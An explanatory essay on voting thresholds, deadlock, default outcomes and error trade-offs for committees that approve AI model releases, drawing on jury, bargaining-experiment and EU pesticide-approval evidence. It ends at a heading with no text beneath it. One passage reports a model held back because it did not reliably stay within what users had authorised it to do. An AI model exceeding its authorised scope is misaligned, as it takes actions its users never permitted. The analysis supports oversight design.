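# Decision rules and deadlock in bodies that oversee AI release and safety

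## What a decision rule is and what counts as deadlock

When an AI company has trained a new model, several people with different interests may have to decide whether the company can release it. If they disagree, the outcome depends on their arguments and on the group's decision rule, which sets whose agreement, and how much of it, the group needs to act. For example, four votes out of seven are enough to approve a release under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

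*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes current disagreements like this inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Many employees doubt that their companies can safely release the newest internal models. Some people would keep such models for internal use, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that this does not make them safe. Others would stop training new ones. Still others reject the whole case for slowing down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed talk of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

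### What the bodies decide, and with what power

The choice usually includes options between yes and no, such as release with added safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI (2025) also lists safeguards such as training models to refuse certain requests and monitoring how customers use them. Later in September 2026 the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week before that announcement. Outside the companies, standards organisations agree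 on technical texts that developers may follow, and states negotiate international rules. The United Nations has urged countries to work towards a common framework for AI risks, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

A body may hold one or more of four kinds of power over AI release and safety. One is the power to approve, which includes the power to delay a release. OpenAI, for example, gives its Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Another is the power to advise. A body that can only advise is called an advisory body, and its vote informs a decision that someone else makes. The same committee began as an advisory body when OpenAI (2024) set it up to make recommendations to the full board.

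The power to appoint decision-makers gives a body indirect control over decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the company's directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it has to act through the directors it chooses.

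A body with power to write rules sets general conditions and leaves individual cases to others. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of a release strategy under which a company first puts out a small version of a model, and puts out a larger one only if it observes no meaningful misuse.

The effect of a split vote depends on the body's authority. A four-to-three vote against a launch can stop it if the body has the power to approve releases, but if the body only advises, the chief executive receives a divided recommendation and may launch anyway.

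### The main decision rules

Every decision rule sets how many votes each member has and the threshold, which is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Most of the examples below come from bodies that have nothing to do with AI. Several are taken from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which describes itself as a rough research note based partly on conversations with language models. It is reliable enough for illustrations, but not for more than that.

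- Under a majority rule, more than half of the votes carry a proposal. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present, as Schuett and colleagues report.
- A supermajority is a threshold above one half and below everyone. The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making*, written for an industry standards consortium, requires 75% of the votes cast.
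- Unanimity means that every voting member must vote in favour. The fusion project ITER needs it to admit a new member, on Forethought's listing.
- Consensus is a decision taken without a vote because no member sustains a formal objection. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change normally works by consensus.
- A winner-take-all arrangement gives the whole power of decision to whichever side holds a majority or wins the office. One special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the other 49.9% can never outvote them.
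- A proportional arrangement gives seats or votes to groups according to their size or stake. ITER weights votes by contribution: Europe has about 45.6% and each of the six other members about 9.1%.
- A veto holder is a person or group whose refusal alone prevents a decision. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and the agreement of the five permanent members, so any one of those five can stop it.

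Among 266 international organisations after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, according to figures that Forethought reproduces. One organisation often uses different rules for different questions, which these shares don't show.

Consensus causes the most confusion, because standards organisations define it more loosely than the list above does. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as general agreement with no sustained opposition on matters of substance from any "important part of the concerned interests". Consensus need not imply unanimity, according to a note in the entry. Somebody therefore has to judge whether an objection is sustained, concerns a matter of substance and comes from an important interest. This means a lone objector may be unable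 to block a decision that the stricter definition would let them block.

A voting threshold can also give a member a veto that no text grants. Under unanimity, every member has one. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in economic distress, derives each member's votes from its quota and needs 85% of the weighted votes to change quotas. Any country with more than 15% can block such a change by itself, and only the United States has that much.

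A vote with more than two options can also be decided by plurality, which means the option with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half. If three members of a seven-member committee want an unrestricted release, two want a release to trusted testers only, and two want no release, no option has a majority. Under a plurality rule, the committee would release the model without restrictions, although four members voted for something else.

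### Deadlock, dilution and breakdown

People use "deadlock" for several kinds of failure that call for different remedies. Strictly, deadlock is a body's failure to reach any decision on a question before it. For example, Forethought reports that the IMF's 85% requirement currently blocks changes to quotas that give some members too many votes and others too few.

Dilution is agreement reached only by weakening a proposal until nobody blocks it. Suppose two experts on a release committee propose that an outside laboratory must test every model before launch, and the managers refuse. The experts change "must" to "should, where practicable", and the motion passes unanimously, but the company has no new obligation to test anything. A compromise that made outside testing compulsory for only the most capable models would not be dilution, because it would keep much of the proposal's purpose. Dilution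 is therefore harder to count than deadlock, because it requires judging what the original proposal was for.

A body breaks down when resignations, walkouts, dismissal or suspension leave it unable to work. Schuett and colleagues describe two examples from technology companies. Google closed its external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its appointees. At Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. On this account, the problems were Google's choice of members and Axon's conduct, so a lower voting threshold would not have saved either body.

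A delay that a body has chosen is not a deadlock. OpenAI, for example, gave reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a committee voted to hold a model or could not agree on it, because the model goes unreleased either way and few AI bodies publish their votes.

The effect of a deadlock depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the body decides nothing. A charter might keep a model unreleased until the committee approves it, or let the model ship on a set date unless the committee objects. The World Trade Organization uses consensus with both kinds of default. It seeks consensus to adopt ordinary decisions, so one determined objector can hold a proposal up. In trade disputes it uses "reverse consensus", under which a ruling takes effect unless the members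 agree by consensus to reject it, so a single member who wants the ruling can save it. Whether a body that cannot agree ends up too cautious or too permissive therefore depends on its default as well as its threshold.

### A seven-member release committee

A hypothetical committee has three company managers, two independent experts, one investor and one representative of the public. Each has one vote, all seven attend, nobody abstains, and a motion to refuse a model must meet the same threshold as a motion to release it. The managers and the investor vote to release a new model, while the experts and the public representative vote against.

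| Rule | Votes needed | How the 4–3 split ends | "No" votes needed to block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | The committee releases the model | 4 |
| Five of seven | 5 | Deadlock, one vote short; the default outcome applies | 3 |
| Unanimity | 7 | Deadlock, three votes short; the default outcome applies | 1 |

With seven votes and two options, a majority rule cannot produce a deadlock, because one side always has at least four. A rule requiring five of seven votes produces a deadlock only when the committee splits 4–3 in either direction. Under a unanimity rule, any split produces one. If a charter set a threshold only for approval and kept unapproved models unreleased, refusing a model and failing to decide on it would have the same practical effect.

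The rules also change who has to persuade whom. Under a majority rule, the three managers need only one more vote, such as the investor's. Under a five-of-seven rule, the managers and the investor must also persuade an expert or the public representative. The five-of-seven rule also lets the three managers block any motion to refuse a model by voting together.

Anthropic's board of directors, which governs the whole company and not only its releases, also had seven seats when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described it, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Common shareholders elected two directors, preferred shareholders one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust four. One of the trust's seats was empty, so the six sitting directors could split 3–3. The chief executive, who was one of the six, broke ties, so his side needed only three votes.

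### How many choices a founder has to make

The table leaves out most of the questions a real charter has to settle. Schuett and colleagues list eleven questions about how an AI ethics board makes decisions, from what majority is required to how minutes are kept, and treat whether those decisions are binding as a separate question. Several of the eleven seem administrative, but any of them can reverse the 4–3 result.

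The founder has to specify whether a majority means a majority of all members or only of those present. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if seven attend, a majority of those present is four. A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count, limits how few votes can pass a decision. Suppose a seven-member release committee counts only members present and sets its quorum at four. Three members can then release a model on a day when three colleagues are away. A quorum of five would prevent a vote that day, but it would also let any three members block a vote by staying away. Opponents would then have the same blocking power as under a five-of-seven threshold, if they are willing to boycott the meeting.

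Abstentions matter as much. The Open Group leaves them out when it calculates its 75%, and it requires no quorum. If four members of the release committee vote yes, one votes no and two abstain, the proposal passes under that method with 80% of the votes cast, but it would fail with 57% if all seven members were counted. Schuett and colleagues also hold that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. That would plausibly exclude the investor, turning the 4–3 vote into a 3–3 tie. A strict reading would also exclude the managers, leaving three voters, too few for a quorum of four.

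A charter also needs to set out who can vote. It can give a vote to every member, to only some members, or to an outside expert on a particular question. If the public representative may speak but not vote, the same disagreement becomes 4–2, which meets the two-thirds threshold that four votes out of seven did not. Founders can also depart from one vote per person, for example through quadratic voting, which lets members express how strongly they feel as well as which side they are on. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards not to do this. Proxy voting, in which an absent member asks someone else to vote on their behalf, would reduce the effect of absences, but Meta's Oversight Board does not allow it.

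Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority requirement or quorum could "bias the board towards inaction". They argue this from how boards are designed, illustrated with a handful of existing boards, and do not measure how often boards fail to decide. They also assume that inaction is the danger. This is true for a board that must act to stop a release, but less obvious for one that must act to permit it.

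How often a body meets can matter as much as its voting threshold. Google's council planned four meetings a year, and Axon's board held two official ones. If a company finishes a model between meetings and the board cannot call a special session, no vote takes place and the default outcome applies. Even a binding vote may not be final, since a contract can let the company's directors override the ethics board if they reach the same majority that it did. Under such a clause, a 4–3 refusal would be far easier to overturn than a unanimous one.

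## How voting thresholds and vetoes change the chance of deadlock

The chance that the seven-member release committee deadlocks depends on its voting threshold and on how likely its members are to disagree. A first estimate can assume that each member favours release with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that both "release" and "hold" need enough votes to meet the threshold.

### The calculation for seven members

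Under these assumptions the number of votes for release follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* votes for release is

P(*k*) = C(7, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(7−*k*)

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the *k* members who vote for release. There are 35 ways to pick four members out of seven, and also 35 ways to pick three. The four values that matter are:

- P(4) = 35 × 0.4096 × 0.008 ≈ 0.115
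- P(3) = 35 × 0.512 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.029
- P(7) = 0.8^7 ≈ 0.210
- P(0) = 0.2^7 ≈ 0.00001

A simple majority never deadlocks. The five-of-seven rule deadlocks on a 4–3 split, which has probability P(3) + P(4), or about 14%. Unanimity deadlocks with probability 1 − P(7) − P(0), or about 79%. Most deadlocks under the five-of-seven rule involve models that a simple majority would have released.

The results depend heavily on the 0.8, and on the assumption that members make up their minds separately.

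| How the members vote | Deadlock, five of seven | Deadlock, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each favouring release with probability 0.8 | 14% | 79% |
| Independently, with probability 0.6 | 48% | 97% |
| Independently, with probability 0.95 | 0.4% | 30% |
| With probability 0.8, but all follow one shared test result on half of the models | 7% | 40% |
| With probability 0.8, but the three managers always vote together | 19% | 67% |

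Real committee members read the same safety evaluations and talk to each other. The fourth row shows the chance of deadlock if half of the models have test results so clear that all seven members vote the same way, for release in 80% of cases and against it in the rest. Those models never cause a deadlock, so the overall chance halves under both rules.

Bloc voting has a less predictable effect. If the three managers always vote together, the committee has only five separate opinions instead of seven, which makes unanimity easier to reach. But the bloc makes deadlock more likely under the five-of-seven rule. When the managers oppose release, the other four members are too few to approve it, and the managers need two of those four to hold the model. If the same four members always favour release and the same three always oppose it, the five-of-seven rule produces a deadlock every time.

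### Veto holders and the room for agreement

The binomial model treats the proposal as fixed. In practice members can rewrite it, so deadlock depends on whether any version exists that every veto holder prefers to the current situation. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) built a theory on this idea to compare national governments, calling veto holders "veto players".

Political scientists call the set of options that can beat the status quo its "winset". When every veto holder must agree, the winset contains only the options that all of them prefer to the status quo. *Tsebelis Veto Players*, a set of notes on Tsebelis's 2002 book, explains that adding a veto holder can shrink the winset or leave it the same. The winset also tends to shrink as the veto holders' preferences move further apart.

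Suppose a company currently sends each model to an outside laboratory for two weeks before release, and someone proposes changing the period. Each veto holder has an ideal number of weeks and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The head of safety wants six weeks. She would accept anything between two and ten, because ten weeks is as far from six as the current two.

| Veto holders and their ideal number of weeks | Periods they all prefer to two weeks |
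|---|---|
| Head of safety (6) | Between 2 and 10 |
| Head of safety (6), outside expert (8) | Between 2 and 10 |
| Head of safety (6), head of product (4) | Between 2 and 6 |
| Head of safety (6), head of product (4), head of legal (5) | Between 2 and 6 |
| Head of safety (6), investor (1) | None |

The outside expert's veto changes nothing, because the expert would accept every period that the head of safety would accept. The head of legal's veto also changes nothing, because that person's position falls between two existing ones. The head of product's veto does narrow the range of possible periods. If he moved from four weeks to three, the range would shrink further, to between two and four weeks. The investor wants less testing than the company already does, so she and the head of safety cannot agree on any change.

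Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, because three veto holders who prefer four, five and six weeks of testing can still reach an agreement, while two cannot if one prefers six weeks and the other prefers one. The chance of deadlock also depends on the current length of testing. If the company already tested for twelve weeks, the expert's veto would no longer be redundant, because the head of safety would accept almost any cut but the expert would refuse a cut to four weeks or fewer.

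A veto holder can also be a group that decides by majority, such as a board of trustees. Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the members' views become more alike. When the group is divided, a proposer has more possible majorities to appeal to.

The example has only one issue, and adding a second can make a deal possible. The investor might accept four weeks of testing if the company also agreed to sell the model in more countries. The theory describes which agreements are possible, but people don't always reach them. The heads of safety and product both prefer four or five weeks to two, but they could still be arguing over whether to choose four weeks or five when the launch date passes.

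### The cost of haggling and the cost of being outvoted

This kind of haggling is central to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, set out its argument. A person has to choose a decision rule for a group without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. They should consider two costs:

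- External costs are the harm that the group's decisions do to them when they lose. These costs fall as the threshold rises, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can then block a harmful decision.
- Decision costs are the time and effort that members spend on reaching agreement. These costs rise with the threshold and are highest under unanimity, when each member can hold out for concessions.

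A group should require one more vote to pass a decision as long as the extra protection against harmful decisions is worth more than the extra bargaining. The best threshold depends on the decision, and Miller and Vanberg stress that Buchanan and Tullock didn't want majority rule for everything. Decisions that could do great harm may need higher thresholds, and changes to the rules themselves may need unanimity. On this reasoning, an AI company might let a simple majority choose a testing contractor but require five votes out of seven to release a model with dangerous capabilities.

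Under unanimity, a few people who would be hurt slightly can veto a project that would help most people a lot. Miller and Vanberg argue that if the gains exceed the losses, the winners can get the losers' votes by compensating them. This works for an investor who fears losing revenue, but the argument is much less convincing for an expert who thinks an AI model is dangerous, because no payment makes the model safer.

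The claim that unanimity removes external costs also holds only for people with a vote. A release committee of managers and investors could unanimously approve a model that harms the public.

### Bargaining experiments

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people bargain harder when they have a veto. The opposite is also plausible, because a member might hesitate to be the only person blocking a proposal. Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 students at Oxford, half under majority rule and half under unanimity. Groups of three had to divide £20. Each student proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one proposal at random to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. The students played 15 times for money, in new groups each time.

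Standard game theory predicts no delay under either majority rule or unanimity. After a rejection, 90% of the money remains, and each of the three players can expect a third of it on average, or 30% of the original sum, so a player should accept any offer of at least that much. The proposer can keep about 70% under majority rule, which requires only one other vote, and about 40% under unanimity, which requires both.

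In the experiment, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap would appear even if individuals voted the same way under both rules, because unanimity requires one more person to agree. But individuals also rejected low offers more often under unanimity. When the offer was about 30%, they rejected it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under majority rule. The rule had no detectable effect on how people responded to more generous offers, which they usually accepted.

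Miller and Vanberg suggest that rejecting an offer is riskier under majority rule, because the next proposer may leave out whoever rejected it. In the last ten periods of the experiment, more than three-quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one player nothing, while nearly every proposal under unanimity gave each player at least 30%. The veto protected players from a bad deal and slowed agreement, as Buchanan and Tullock expected.

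The evidence for a difference in passage rates is only moderately strong. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Miller and Vanberg note that the test treats votes by the same people as independent, which may overstate the strength of the evidence. The experiment also measured delay more than deadlock, because a group whose proposal failed could usually try again.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) also found that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule, in small and large groups alike. Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimous agreement to become especially difficult as groups grew, but the experiment did not show this. In an experiment by Kagel and colleagues, which Miller and Vanberg summarise, one of three players had a veto. That player won a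 larger share, and agreement took longer.

*Legislative bargaining with costly communication* comes closer to testing deadlock itself. In its experiment, players could talk before anyone made a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end with no deal. Groups talked longer under unanimity, so they ran a greater risk of ending with no deal.

Delay can be useful, however. Eraslan and Merlo (2002) studied bargaining over a sum that may grow, so groups can gain by waiting. They showed that majority rule can lead groups to agree too early, according to *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*. A release committee that expects important test results next month is in a similar position.

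### What juries show

Criminal juries in the United States offer evidence from real decisions. They resemble the release committee in the calculation because either verdict usually has to meet the voting threshold. *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis, 2026) explains that in 49 states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to convict or acquit. If the jurors cannot agree, the jury is "hung" and the prosecution may try the defendant again. Oregon, the exception, accepts an acquittal by ten votes to two.

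The independent-voting model greatly overestimates how often juries hang. If each of twelve jurors independently voted to convict with probability 0.8, 93% of juries would hang under unanimity and 44% under a ten-of-twelve rule. The legal scholars Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel studied 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s and found that 5.5% ended in a hung jury. The rate was 5.6% in places that required unanimity and 3.1% in places that allowed majority verdicts, according to *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (2002), a study by Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues for the National Center for State Courts.

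The gap may simply reflect juries with only one or two holdouts, which made up 42% of the hung juries that Kalven and Zeisel examined. If a ten-of-twelve rule had turned exactly those cases into verdicts, the rate of hung juries would have fallen from 5.6% to about 3.2%, close to the rate they found under majority verdicts. But they also concluded that jurors who held out to the end had usually had allies at the start. This suggests that a release committee is more likely to deadlock because of a sizeable initial minority than because of one eccentric member.

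But comparing places with different rules can mislead, because the places also differ in other ways. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues gathered figures from 30 large counties for 1996 to 1998. On average 6.2% of juries hung, but the rate ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles, even though both required unanimity. Federal criminal juries, which also had to be unanimous, hung in only 2.1% to 3.0% of trials between 1980 and 1997, slightly below Kalven and Zeisel's rate for places that allowed majority verdicts.

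Some of this variation arises because some courts count a jury as hung if it deadlocks on at least one charge, while others do so only if it deadlocks on every charge. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found no links between hung-jury rates and population density, ethnic diversity or crime rates, though their sample was small.

Louisiana provides a better test because it changed its rule. It used to allow convictions by ten votes out of twelve. In 2018, voters chose to require unanimity for crimes committed from 2019 onwards, and the Supreme Court extended the requirement to all cases in 2020. District attorneys had predicted many more hung juries. The Times-Picayune and The Advocate's *Louisiana DAs warned unanimous verdicts would cause a slew of hung juries* (2024) compared nearly 2,000 trials before the change with 542 after it in seven busy districts, and found that the share of hung juries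 was 4.6% before and 4.4% after.

With only 542 trials in the later group, a true rise of nearly two percentage points could have been missed by chance. But the vote counts suggest a larger rise. If about 40% of hung juries come down to one or two holdouts, and nothing else had changed, the new rule should have raised the hung jury rate from 4.6% to nearly 8%. A rise that large could not easily have been missed by chance, so something else must have changed.

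### Whether unanimity makes people try harder to agree

Supporters of unanimity argue that it makes members deliberate longer and look harder for a compromise, because a majority cannot outvote the minority. If so, the binomial calculation overstates the chance of deadlock, since it assumes that nobody changes their mind.

Experiments with mock juries support part of this argument. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues describe work by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), who found that juries under non-unanimous rules deliberated for less time and often stopped once they had enough votes. Juries that needed unanimity were more likely to discuss the evidence before voting, and juries that did so were less likely to deadlock than those that started with a vote. However, mock jurors often face a time limit, and their verdicts don't affect a real defendant.

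In Louisiana, prosecutors and defence lawyers told The Times-Picayune and The Advocate that deliberations had become longer since the change. They thought jurors who would once have been outvoted were now being persuaded. In one murder trial, eleven jurors quickly agreed on manslaughter, and the twelfth, who favoured murder, eventually joined them. Lawyers also thought juries were reaching more compromise verdicts, usually convictions on a lesser charge. These are the lawyers' impressions, not counts. Prosecutors also chose jurors more carefully and sometimes negotiated more over guilty pleas, so the cases that reached a jury may have changed too.

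A unanimous vote does not prove that the majority persuaded anyone. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues distinguish between people who change their minds because of an argument and people who give in to avoid rejection by the group, though both cast the same vote. If an expert on a release committee gives in to pressure from six colleagues, the deadlock ends, but the committee also loses the warning that the veto was meant to protect.

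The jury and bargaining results seem to conflict on how much unanimity matters. One likely reason is that jurors have little to gain from holding out, while Miller and Vanberg's students could earn more money by rejecting an offer. Jurors also work under a judge who can send them back to try again. Members of a release committee have to judge whether a model is safe, as a jury judges evidence, but some of them also stand to gain or lose from the launch. The jury results are a better guide when members share a goal but disagree about the facts, and the bargaining results are better when members want different things.

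## What happens when no decision is reached, and which errors follow

When a body deadlocks, the default outcome determines whether the model ships, so a deadlock is never neutral. The calculation in which seven members each independently favour release with probability 0.8 shows how much the default matters.

| Votes needed to approve or refuse | Models released, if unapproved models stay unreleased | Models released, if models ship unless refused |
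|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 97% | 97% |
| Five of seven | 85% | 99.5% |
| All seven | 21% | Almost 100% |

A higher threshold therefore makes the committee more cautious if launches need its approval, and more permissive if they go ahead unless it acts. A power to delay launches, like the one OpenAI gives its safety committee, belongs in the right-hand column if launches go ahead by default.

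Members who prefer the default don't have to win a vote, because they can stall by asking for another report or missing the meeting. This is one argument for making the default the outcome that is easier to undo. A company that holds a model back can still release it next month, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it cannot recall the copies. The argument is weaker if holding the model back also does lasting harm, for example by delaying a medical use.

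The evidence on defaults and errors comes from school budgets, pesticide licences and laboratory juries, so applying it to AI bodies is an inference.

### Why a bad default helps whoever makes the proposal

Defaults also affect the decisions that bodies do reach. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which only one party, the "agenda setter", can make a proposal, and everyone else must accept it or get the default. Its main example is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and needs a majority of local voters to approve it. The voters compare the proposal with the default, not with their ideal budget, so a worse default lets the superintendent ask for more.

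Suppose the median voter wants to spend $10 million. Half of the other voters want to spend less and half want to spend more. Every voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and votes yes when indifferent.

| Budget if the proposal fails | Largest budget that can pass |
|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million |
| $4 million | $16 million |
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $10 million or more | No increase can pass |

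If the fallback is zero, the median voter accepts a budget twice the size she wants, because the alternative is no schools. The superintendent in this model knows what the voters want and never loses a vote. The bad fallback prevents deadlock, but it gives the superintendent a larger budget than most voters would choose. Romer and Rosenthal make the same point about a highway department that proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, and if it is bad enough, they may approve a price that every one of them thinks is too high.

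A change in Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, voters there had to approve any school budget above an amount set by law from the district's spending in 1916. In many districts that amount was zero. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost the vote could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setters' power to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The study is useful because the rule itself changed, though it covers only one state and two of its three authors had proposed the theory.

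A cautious default can lead to a less cautious decision. Suppose only managers can make proposals to a release committee, and they want as little outside testing as possible. The member whose vote they need would prefer six weeks of it. If the committee approves nothing, the model stays unreleased. If she thinks leaving it unreleased is no better than releasing it after four weeks of testing, the managers can get her vote by proposing four weeks. If the company would go bankrupt without the launch, she might accept one week. Letting other members propose amendments would weaken the managers' position, because she could then vote for six weeks.

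Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, each voted on against the result of the earlier votes. In this model, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default was, provided voters' preferences meet a condition called manipulability, which holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough. If one executive makes every proposal, a founder's carefully chosen default may therefore give less protection than the charter appears to give.

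### Crops and weedkiller in the European Union

A deadlock can also pass the decision to someone else. The European Union uses this rule to authorise genetically modified crops and pesticides such as glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup.

After scientific agencies assess a product, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts an authorisation. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft in a standing committee. Supporting or blocking it takes a "qualified majority", which DW gives as 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that threshold, the committee delivers "no opinion", and the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again under the same rule. If they deadlock again, the Commission may adopt the draft itself.

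This procedure dates from an EU regulation of 2011. Previously, a deadlocked draft went to the Council, where national ministers meet, and the Commission had to adopt it if the ministers also reached no qualified majority for or against it. Under the 2011 regulation, the Commission may adopt such a draft but doesn't have to. This change made less difference than it seems to, because other EU laws still oblige the Commission to give applicants an answer.

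One country's vote can decide whether a committee deadlocks, as the votes on glyphosate show. In November 2017 the standing committee deadlocked on a five-year renewal, but the appeal committee approved it later that month, by 18 countries to 9 with one abstention, after Germany switched from abstaining to voting in favour. The 18 countries had just over 65% of the population, so the proposal would have failed without Germany.

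The committees never reached a decision on the next renewal of glyphosate. In November 2022 the appeal committee deadlocked on a one-year extension, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*, and the Commission granted it. On 13 October 2023 the standing committee deadlocked on a further ten years, and the European Commission (2023) referred the proposal to the appeal committee, which deadlocked too, on 16 November. The approval was due to expire on 15 December, and the Commission announced that it was now obliged to decide. It renewed glyphosate for ten years, with conditions and restrictions, because the European Food Safety Authority had found no critical areas of concern, according to EUbusiness (2023).

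Few governments openly opposed the renewal. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg as voting against, and Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium as abstaining. The five abstaining countries have more than half of the EU's population, so neither side could have reached 65% however the other 22 voted. Under this rule, an abstention makes it as hard for either side to reach a majority as a vote against that side would.

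The Commission also had little reason to compromise. Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* reports that the proposal that failed in October went to the appeal committee unchanged. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter can't control the default. Here the Commission wrote the proposal and would also make the decision if the committee reached none, so only a qualified majority against the proposal could have stopped it.

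Deadlock is normal for genetically modified crops. The European Commission acknowledged in a 2015 review that it usually authorised them without the support of a qualified majority of member states. It later reported that in 2015 and 2016 it had been obliged to take 17 decisions on sensitive products, including these crops and glyphosate, after member states failed to agree.

Critics argue that this procedure blurs responsibility. A government that expects trouble from farmers if it votes no, and from environmental groups if it votes yes, can abstain and then blame the Commission. The Commission can reply that the law forced it to decide. Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, complained about this in 2016, and a year later the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee and publishing how each country voted. But the procedure does give applicants an answer, based on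 a scientific assessment, even when governments would rather not give one.

An AI company would create similar incentives if it let the chief executive decide whenever the release committee deadlocked. Members could abstain from awkward votes, and a chief executive who also drafted the proposals would have little reason to persuade them.

### Holding back safe models and releasing dangerous ones

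Even if committee members all want to release safe models and hold back dangerous ones, the decision rule affects how often they get it wrong. The oldest result on this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If group members judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time in a group of seven and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

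The theorem also implies that if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right just 29% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

Condorcet's result doesn't distinguish between approving a bad project and rejecting a good one. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz did so in the 1980s, when they compared organisations in which any one reviewer can approve a project with those in which every reviewer must approve it. They later extended the analysis to committees with thresholds in between. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, independently. If either can approve a release, the company releases 99% of the safe models and 84% of the dangerous ones. If both must approve, it releases 81% of the safe models and 36% of the dangerous ones. Requiring more approvals always blocks more dangerous models but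 also more safe ones. The best threshold depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each mistake is.

If the same reviewers make up the seven-member release committee, each member objects to a safe model with probability 0.1 and spots and objects to a dangerous one with probability 0.4. The binomial formula from the deadlock calculation gives the chance of each number of objections. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.9^7 for safe models and 1 − 0.6^7 for dangerous ones.

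| Objections needed to stop release | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 97% |
| 2 | 15% | 84% |
| 3 | 3% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 29% |

If one objection is enough to block a release, the committee catches nearly every dangerous model but also stops half of the safe ones. If four objections are required, it stops almost no safe models but catches fewer dangerous ones than a single member would alone. This reverses the usual case of Condorcet's jury theorem, because each member misses a dangerous model more often than not.

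A founder can choose between these rules by comparing how bad the two errors are. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Requiring one objection instead of two stops about 33 more safe models and prevents 1.3 more dangerous releases, or roughly 26 extra safe models stopped for each extra dangerous one. Requiring two instead of three stops about four extra safe models for each extra dangerous one. A founder who thinks a dangerous release is ten times as bad as holding back a safe model should require two objections, while one who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should require only one.

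The probabilities here are invented, and the calculation assumes that members judge independently. Members who all rely on the same test report will object together or not at all. If that happens for half of the models, the one-objection rule stops 69% of dangerous models instead of 97%, and 31% of safe ones instead of 52%. Seven members catch more dangerous models than one member would only if they look for different problems, so having them run separate tests may matter as much as the number of objections required.

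### How a veto can change the way people vote

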